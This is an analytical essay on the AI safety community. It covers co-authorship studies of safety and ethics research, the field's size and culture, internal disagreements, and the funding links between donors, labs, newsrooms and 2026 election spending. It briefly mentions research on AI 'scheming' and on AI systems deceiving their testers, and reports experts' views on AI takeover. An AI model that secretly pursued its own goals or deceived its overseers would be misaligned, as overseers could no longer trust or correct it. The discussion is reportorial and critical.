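Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right, since their own table classes 51 percent of these authors as mixed. The description also conflicts with their scoring method, which counts someone as pure safety only if all their papers score 1 and as pure ethics only if all their papers score 0. A paper written by one of each would have to score both 1 and 0, so a network of pure authors would have no ties between the groups and a homophily of 100 percent.

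The published percentages show what probably happened. Let *S* be the share of ties within safety, *E* the share within ethics and *C* the share that cross between them:

*C* = 100 − 83.1 = 16.9

*S* ÷ (*S* + *C*) = 0.735, so *S* ≈ 46.9

*E* ÷ (*E* + *C*) = 0.682, so *E* ≈ 36.2

The three percentages add up to 100, so none of the ties can be to a separate mixed group. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to safety or ethics, most likely whichever the author leaned towards, although they don't explain the rule. Someone with nine safety papers and one ethics paper would then count as mixed in the table but as a safety researcher in the network.

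The two figures are compatible on that reading. Half of the people who publish regularly on these subjects have done some work in the vocabulary of both, and most of their co-authors lean the same way they do. This division is milder than the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

Their method also inflates the measured homophily. It labels authors by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. If two researchers have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each one's record is identical, whether or not their interests are otherwise similar. Big teams make this worse, because a paper with ten authors can create 45 ties. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between a paper and its authors, so the random networks lack this built-in similarity and are too weak a baseline. A stricter test would label each author using only the papers written without the co-author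 in question. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so someone could run this test.

### The people who link the groups

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the table behind this claim ranks authors, not papers. They took pairs of one safety author and one ethics author and found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people, appeared in 88.1 percent of those chains. The top 1 percent, about 46 people, appeared in 58.0 percent.

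These numbers are weak evidence that a few mediators hold two hostile camps together. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5 percent still carried 86.4 percent of the chains and the top 1 percent carried 52.9 percent. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore appear between any two groups of authors picked at random from the same network, because every field has a few people who write with many others.

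They also argue that the links are fragile, and that removing the best-connected authors damages them much faster than in the random networks. But their table shows less damage in the real network. After they removed 200 authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 5 percent fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 in the random networks with shuffled labels and 59 in those with redrawn ties.

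The evidence on distance is better. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors and 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Safety looks like a single cluster, while ethics looks like scattered small groups, as one might expect of a field that draws on law, sociology and philosophy as well as computing.

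### Who the map leaves out

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, because nobody has vetted them and many later appear at conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, and that people often discuss the newest safety research in preprints and on blogs. Ethics has two conferences of its own, FAccT and AIES, which supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. The map therefore covers much of the ethics community through its own conferences, but only those safety researchers who submit to conferences that aren't dedicated to safety.

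The missing safety researchers are probably the more insular ones. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Including such researchers would probably raise the homophily figure.

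The keywords cause a different problem. The safety list includes "existential risk" and "shutdown problem", but also "interpretability", "out-of-distribution", "testing" and "validation", which are common terms throughout machine learning. Gemini removed many irrelevant papers, yet 9,634 people were still classified as pure safety authors. That is several times any published estimate of the number of people who work on AI safety full time. Many of them must be ordinary machine learning researchers who study why models fail and have no connection with effective altruism or interest in human extinction. The 83.1 percent therefore describes two broad research topics, and is weaker evidence than it seems about the community whose members warn of catastrophe.

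Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's selection of papers captures the safety community better. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018, and their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier review and from the output of 35 organisations and individuals known for safety work. They compared the papers' subjects using software that groups similar titles and abstracts. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that has already happened, and safety papers with anticipating risks from more capable systems. Concerns about transparency, irreproducible results and weak governance appeared in both. Because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by source, they could not measure how many researchers belong to both camps, but their result shows that people can work on the same problem without working together.

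Whether the two are separate fields depends partly on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is AI safety. On that view, research into biased hiring software belongs to the field, and the division Roytburg and Miller measured is within it. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the simple view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

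### How many people work on AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so estimates come from adding up staff lists. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work. His estimate for 2022 was a total of 400.

A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint estimated how many people work on safety at the frontier labs. After the labs declined to give numbers, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. It counted broadly, including security staff and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google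 DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low but wouldn't supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, and that the 119 people attributed to it therefore excluded many whose job is to reduce risk.

The two estimates define the field differently, so they shouldn't be added together. Both suggest that it has perhaps one or two thousand people. It is growing fast at the entry level. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

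The field gets a lot of attention for its size. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI, says that "something like a fifth" of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the hundred most influential people in AI come from the safety field. She worries that readers will mistake their opinions for the consensus of AI experts. Her fraction is a rough personal count, and it means that about four-fifths of the people listed come from outside the field. But if she is about right, this small community still received about twenty places on each list.

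### A shared way of making knowledge

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues examine why people who write together think alike, which co-authorship data doesn't show. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. According to an announcement by CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they studied this community at four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

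Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about humanity's future. She decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends her evenings reading safety research on the same forums. At each step, the same people advise her, supply her evidence and judge her work. Members of the community now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the public hears their ideas from several kinds of organisation at once, which an outsider may mistake for independent confirmation.

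Much AI safety research appears on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rational thinking, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that authors join the Alignment Forum by winning the trust of existing members, typically by posting good work on LessWrong, and that doing alignment research for a living is not enough. University departments also choose their own members, but they have to answer to journals and funding bodies they don't control. In AI safety, the journals and funding bodies often belong to the same circle as the researchers, and many of the grants and fellowships come from donors close to effective altruism.

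Transformer, itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, argues that this invites groupthink. It cites a paper in which researchers compared work on "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. The researchers observed that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming.

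People inside the field accept some of this and defend the rest, mainly by citing the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone who expects human-level AI within two years will be reluctant to spend time writing. According to the same article, peer review in computer science has become poor, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT.

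A more general objection to Ahmed and colleagues is that they studied only one community. They acknowledge that they did not examine parallel groups such as AI ethics in depth, so their work can't show whether safety researchers are unusual. AI ethics also has conferences, mentors and founding texts, and a sociologist could probably describe a student's progress through the field in similar terms. Ahmed and colleagues also wrote for a sympathetic audience. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that their article appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday whose editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

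### Disagreement inside the field

Researchers who share methods can still disagree about conclusions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 for FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might lead to disaster, what the safety community should do and what it had done wrong. He found less agreement than he had expected.

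| Subject | One view | Opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | Roughly yes: 7 | Roughly no: 4 |
| A misaligned AI will seize control | Accept to some degree: 7 | Reject: 2 |
| Progress will jump suddenly once AI can do AI research | Likely: 4 | Unlikely: 1 |
| Governments should regulate AI development | Stress it: 7 | Unenthusiastic: 2 |
| Campaigners should call for a pause | In favour: 1 | Against: 3 |

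The numbers don't add up to 17 because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. If seven people are counted as accepting a view, others who weren't asked about it may accept it too.

Researchers disagree about basic matters. Alex Turner argued that the classic story of a machine that misreads its instructions no longer fits, since language models usually do what people mean. He thought that if an AI took over, it would be because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and of permanent extreme inequality at about 5 percent, and wanted more open-source AI as a remedy. Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions once unreliable AI systems ran them. A newspaper reader who knows the field through Yudkowsky would have little idea that these views exist.

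McLean warns against treating his numbers as survey results. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which made disagreement more likely. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, was available, so a strongly pessimistic faction is missing. All 17 interviewees at least partly accepted that AI could be an existential risk, so the interviews could not test the claim outsiders most want tested. Ahmed and colleagues had the opposite bias, because they defined their community by its shared ideas and so were bound to find some. McLean's interviews are also more than two years old, and opinions may have changed since, particularly on a pause.

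Many interviewees nonetheless shared the critics' complaints about the field. Eight thought it too insular, and two of them mentioned its habit of dismissing AI ethics. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, said AI safety and AI ethics often faced the same technical problems, since stopping a language model from producing toxic text is a good test of whether anyone can align it at all. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract argument. Evan Hubinger replied that researchers a few years earlier had no highly capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do.

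Four people said that those in the field defer too readily to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the researcher Paul Christiano. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many defer without realising it. Jamie Bernardi said that AI safety had become a major influence on policy while relying on the judgement of very few people.

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), a later study with more interviews, also describes a divided community. It draws on 61 interviews about effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and on others about tropical disease and cultured meat. Effective altruists argued over what to fund and how far to trust their own calculations. Several doubted their expertise, and one remarked that the main advocates for the movement's causes had no academic or professional background in them,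 and that "everybody is self-taught".

The people who make the arguments are still rather alike. Taillandier and colleagues cite surveys from around 2019 which found that effective altruists were mostly white, male, aged 25 to 34 and living in the United States or Britain. More than 90 percent had a degree.

### What agreement among similar people is worth

Agreement among people with a common background is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Suppose 20 experts each estimate the danger from AI, and each estimate is the truth plus some error. If the errors are unrelated, they tend to cancel out, and the average is much better than a typical single estimate. But if the experts all learned the same mistaken assumption from the same book, averaging won't remove the error it causes, no matter how many experts are included.

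Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent voices. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler used the idea in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and assume that all the experts are equally accurate. The variance of their average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of a single estimate. With fully independent experts it would be 1/*n*, so a correlated group does as well as an independent group of size

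*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As an illustration, take 20 voices and assume a correlation of 0.5:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9

With a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, 20 experts would be worth about as much as two independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 20 experts would be worth about 6.9 independent ones.

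No one has measured *r* for AI safety, so the 0.5 is an assumption. Homophily is not a substitute measure, since people who write papers together may still make different mistakes. The correlation probably also varies with the question. McLean's interviews suggest that it is fairly low on the question of how a disaster would unfold, since researchers disagree about this even with close colleagues. It may be much higher on whether disaster is a serious possibility, because people who doubt that rarely join the field.

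Safety researchers can reasonably reply that experts may agree because they have seen the same evidence. A shared background doesn't prove that they are wrong. Astronomers share textbooks, teachers and journals, and nobody doubts their eclipse predictions for that reason. But if 20 astronomers work from the same data, the twentieth adds almost nothing to the first, and confidence rests on the data and on a long record of correct predictions. Predictions of human extinction have no such record. A member of the public who hears 20 safety researchers agree should therefore ask about the evidence and give less weight to how many of them agree.

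Hinton and Bengio reached the same view by another route. They spent decades in mainstream computer science and were known for promoting AI before they began to warn against it. Their change of mind is probably stronger evidence for that view than the agreement of two more graduates of a safety fellowship. LeCun's dissent also deserves weight, because he has similar training, shared the Turing Award with them and has most of the same evidence.

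### Whether more contact would help

Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to mix more, with joint conferences and shared tests. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave a reason for caution in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an old method whose success rate they know and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist tries whichever method looks better, reports results to colleagues, and updates their beliefs on all they hear. Zollman ran the model many times, varying who talked to whom.

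Groups in which everyone heard from everyone settled on an answer faster, but they were more often wrong because of bad luck early on. Suppose the old method works 50 percent of the time and the new one 51 percent. In 100 trials, chance alone moves the result by about 5 percentage points, so the better method can easily look worse. In a fully connected group, everyone sees the unlucky result and abandons the new method, so no further evidence arrives to correct them. In a loosely connected group, some scientists don't hear about the result and keep testing the new method. Zollman later applied the idea to stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach tissue, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria caused ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be correct.

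On this account, some distance between the safety and ethics communities could be useful, because each would continue lines of research that the other had given up. The dense ties within the safety community would be more worrying.

Later modellers have narrowed the result considerably. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with many settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, little data and a small difference between the methods. On easier problems, well-connected groups were just as reliable and faster. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed some of the model's simplifying assumptions in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2020) and concluded that the effect of communication depends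 heavily on context.

AI safety resembles the hard case in some ways, since it has few researchers and little data on the systems they fear most. But the scientists in Zollman's model can always run another trial. Researchers can do the same for a biased hiring tool or an AI system that deceives its testers, and Zollman's model may be a fair guide on such questions. They can't run trials of extinction, so a loosely connected community would have no better results to draw on than a close-knit one.

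## Who pays and who knows whom: founders, funders and newsrooms

Some of the people who pay for warnings about AI also paid to start the companies that build it. OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. Its founding announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) carried on its website, named Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer and Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. OpenAI's donors, who included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion. By 2026 the founding group's opinions differed. Bengio was warning of catastrophe, Musk was running a rival lab and Brockman was financing a campaign against strict regulation.

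Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to a trade report that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gives heavily to groups that warn about AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round, announced at $124 million. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

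Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, led the next round, which raised $580 million. The EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, lists two of his colleagues and Tallinn among the other investors. Bankman-Fried's charitable fund had by then pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research, Fortune (2022) reported. Anthropic therefore raised much of its money in its first two years from people who also funded research into the dangers of AI.

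Some funders and founders also had personal ties. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed in its write-up that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

Such ties have an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic may want to back a company that promises to build it carefully and also pay outsiders to watch that company. Self-interest is another possible explanation, since an early investor in Anthropic gains if regulation burdens Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself. But an investor's financial interest can also conflict with the safety cause, because a long pause in training, which some safety groups want, would probably reduce the value of a stake in any frontier lab.

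The newsletter amuse argues for the suspicious reading. It points out that groups that received money from a fund associated with Tallinn helped spread news of an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026, but it concedes that "No document shows Tallinn directing a post".

### Which advocates survive

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and lobbying, shows how few donors an advocacy group may depend on. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Tallinn gave $1 million to its lobbying arm in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund*, which matched the grant to the fund's published table. Open Philanthropy has also given money to another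 grantmaker, the Future of Life Institute.

An advocate whom these donors turn down may find no other funding. The Center for AI Policy was set up to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, wrote on the EA Forum that its traditional donors would not renew their support and that it would have to close within 30 days without new money. He naturally thought the group's work was extremely important, and the donors may have had good reasons to disagree. But their decision also affected who would be available the next time a committee or reporter wanted someone to argue for a strict law.

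A funder can shape the debate without telling grantees what to say, by choosing grantees who already share its beliefs. Lists of grants are good evidence of this kind of selection but poor evidence that a funder controls what its grantees say. Showing control would require something like a contract that restricts what the grantee says, a message asking for a change, or a story dropped after a donor complained.

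### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for fellows to work in government offices and think tanks. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) recounts a 2023 Politico report that Horizon had funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators, and that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute. An office with few technical staff gets an AI specialist for free, and the donor gets someone in the office who probably takes AI risk seriously, though the senator still decides how to vote.

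Tani sees the Politico report as part of a wider effort by allies of the accelerationists to draw attention to their opponents' influence. Open Philanthropy was unhappy with Politico's series of critical stories. It hired more people with experience in political communications and changed its name. Its communications director, Naina Bajekal, told Tani that the foundation sees both great promise and unprecedented risks in AI, and called this "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

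She may be right about how widely people share the view, but that doesn't settle whether a senator should rely on staff whose pay comes from a donor with a position on the bills they work on. The critics also have little evidence of what the fellows did. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* says that fellows have at times worked on policy that affects effective altruists' goals, but nearly any fellow hired to work on AI would do that. Better evidence would be a clause that a fellow drafted and that the senator's office would otherwise have left out.

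### Fellows in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI at established news organisations for several months. Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian, NBC News, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have hosted its fellows. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor, and reports receiving between $100,000 and $1 million each from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

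In late 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute, one of the non-profits that the story portrayed as victims, was also helping to pay the reporter. According to Tani, OpenAI's private complaint to NBC was about who had paid for the reporting, not the reporting itself. NBC added a disclosure to the article.

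Tarbell defends itself by pointing to what it calls a firewall. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the fellows answer to those newsrooms' own editors. Tarbell also says it picks fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. Tani, whose outlet briefly had a fellow but published none of the fellow's work, thinks fellows have produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advises editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

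A firewall of this kind protects individual stories, but the funding still affects how much coverage a subject gets. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. A newsroom that loses reporters on other subjects and gains a free one on AI will publish relatively more about AI, even if every article is fair.

The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show that the fellows covered these subjects more often than other AI reporters did. The examples also support the Examiner's argument less well than it assumes. They include chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and the energy use of data centres, most of which AI ethics researchers would recognise as their own concerns. Even if the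 donors hoped for stories about extinction, many of the articles were about other subjects.

### Company money for local news

OpenAI and Microsoft also pay for journalism, mostly at local newspapers. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* describes a $10 million programme from 2024, run by the Lenfest Institute, a non-profit that supports local news. The companies gave half in cash and half in credit for their own software. Five metropolitan news organisations, including the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Seattle Times, each got $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years.

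In 2023, under a separate agreement, OpenAI gave $5 million in cash and $5 million in software credits to the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit local newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports a renewal worth another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits. With the Lenfest programme, the total is $15 million in cash and $13 million in credits. Tom Rubin, who handles content deals at OpenAI, said the company was committed to such partnerships because they showed that the technology could benefit society.

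The Lenfest specialists build archive search, advertising analytics and transcription tools. Unlike Tarbell, the programme doesn't pay anybody to write about AI, so Tarbell's donors are closer to the content of the news. The technology companies have the more obvious conflict of interest, because they give money to newsrooms that have to report on them, and some of those newsrooms now run on their software.

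Several publications that report on the money behind the AI debate also receive some of it. OpenAI helps pay for Axios's expansion into new cities, which Axios discloses, and Axios says it has editorial independence. Transformer, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, maintains a widely used database of AI election spending. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the database takes its figures from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) every six hours, so anyone can check them against the official filings.

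### Does funded reporting differ?

No published study seems to have compared funded with unfunded reporting on AI, but research on other subjects gives some idea of what to expect. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by car makers that had advertised with them more regularly. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) drew on interviews with people in non-profit international news. It concluded that foundations did not try to influence content directly, but that their money still drew journalists towards long, "impactful" stories on the themes the foundations cared about.

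The first result suggests that company money may make newsrooms gentler on the company, and the second that philanthropic money may affect which subjects newsrooms cover more than how they cover them. Neither result necessarily holds in other settings. For instance, an advertiser can withdraw next month's business, which is a more immediate threat than the end of a two-year grant.

A direct test on AI is feasible. A researcher could take newsrooms that accepted a Tarbell fellow and similar ones that did not, and code their AI articles before and after the fellow arrived, much as Vicsek and colleagues coded articles for whether they stressed benefits or costs. The effect of the fellow would be

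effect = (*F*<sub>after</sub> − *F*<sub>before</sub>) − (*N*<sub>after</sub> − *N*<sub>before</sub>)

where *F* is the share of articles stressing costs in newsrooms with a fellow and *N* the share in newsrooms without one. Suppose *F* rose from 40 to 55 percent while *N* rose from 40 to 50. The news itself got worse for everyone, and only the remaining 5 points could be due to the fellowship. Even those might not be, because an editor who is already planning tougher coverage of AI is more likely to ask for a fellow. Comparing newsrooms that got a fellow with those that applied and narrowly missed out would deal with most of that problem.

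### Election money

The two sides spent far more on the American elections of November 2026 than they are known to have spent on newsrooms. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors, but some of those donors are non-profits, which often don't name their own.

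Leading the Future, the biggest network on the industry's side, started in August 2025. It favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and both of its leaders had held senior roles at Fairshake, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Its main rival, Public First, favors stronger safeguards. Both networks have one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

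A handful of donors supplied much of the money on both sides. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The $75 million from these three households was a little over half of the $140 million that the network said it had raised by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). On the other side, Public First's non-profit had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that by September Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million.

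The totals that such groups announce can include money that has been promised but not yet given. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, while its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. Brockman later backed out of a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An anonymous website, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists another $65 million in two Meta committees that it describes as dormant.

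Figures for the two sides' spending also differ. The earliest comes from CNBC, as relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

| Count | For lighter regulation | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, filings to 20 October (UA.News) | about $34 million | about $39 million |
| Transformer's tracker, to 6 November (Gage) | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
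| Reported after the election (NDTV Profit) | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |

The tracker includes only candidate spending that committees have reported to the FEC, and the final reports were not due until December. The highest figure for Public First is the group's own. Totals also depend on whether they include spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida. In all three counts, though, the advocates of stronger safeguards spent more than their opponents. Both the AI industry and safety donors therefore have money and are using it to buy political influence.

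Both networks also depend on AI money, one from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI's president and from investors in AI companies. This is stronger evidence that industry dominates what the public hears than most counts of news sources are. It is much weaker evidence that a single school of thought dominates, because the two networks spent a good part of their money opposing each other. Some factions had no such money, and Gage found no political spending by the AI ethics camp.

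The donors' other political gifts were even larger. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). AI policy may be one reason for those gifts, but nobody can say how much of the money to count as spending on AI.

### What the election money bought

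The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39. The result is hard to read as a defeat for AI safety because Lasher had also campaigned on it (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

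Molly White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that success rates can mislead because a committee can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future has a better overall record than Public First, with 41 of its 48 candidates winning seats in Congress, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But it also backed many candidates in safe seats, and it lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage lists. In the most expensive of these, two linked committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate seat in South Carolina.

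Victories on the other side are no easier to interpret. Two groups campaigned against 11 candidates friendly to the AI industry, and all 11 lost. But most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

For public voice, whether the campaigns won may matter less than what they led people to talk about. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which was hardly the aim of donors who wanted little regulation. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that the networks also changed their tactics as hostility to AI grew. According to HR NEWS's summary of his figures, the two largest networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5 percent of their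 direct spending into contested general-election races. Another explanation for the early spending, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is that Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to make a candidate known and to influence a candidate's thinking on AI.

Even a winning candidate may not say what the donor wanted. Donalds backed state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, said after the election that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

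### Humans First and the charge of fake grassroots

Donors who want to influence the public between elections can also pay to start a movement. In January 2026 Oliver Zhang, the managing director of the Center for AI Safety, and a colleague incorporated the organisation that became Humans First, which set out to mobilise ordinary Americans against the power of AI companies. It had a progressive wing and a conservative wing. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the conservative wing.

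The Center for AI Safety also lent Humans First money to get started. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC News in March that the group would repay the loan out of donations (NBC News Clone's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* is an unofficial copy of the report). By the summer the group had not repaid it, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was. Transformer could not establish whether the group had other funders.

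Opponents used these facts to argue that the movement was fake. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, called Humans First an effective altruist vehicle disguised to attract the right. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the essay in a post that got more than 21 million views, and Musk called it "troubling". In May the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the movement's "witting or unwitting" conservative face.

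Some of the accusers are part of a campaign themselves. Transformer describes Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which promotes Donald Trump's plan for rapid AI development. Tylor Budowich, the founder of the Innovation Council, called Humans First a "front-group" in Townhall (2026). The Townhall article attributes the movement to Green Party figures and Democratic activists, while The Dossier attributes it to effective altruists.

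The charge is partly right. Staff of a safety organisation created Humans First, and readers of its material should know that. The organisation had received millions from Moskovitz's foundation, although there is no record of any of that money going to the loan. The Center for AI Safety denied seeding the group on behalf of effective altruism, and said that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

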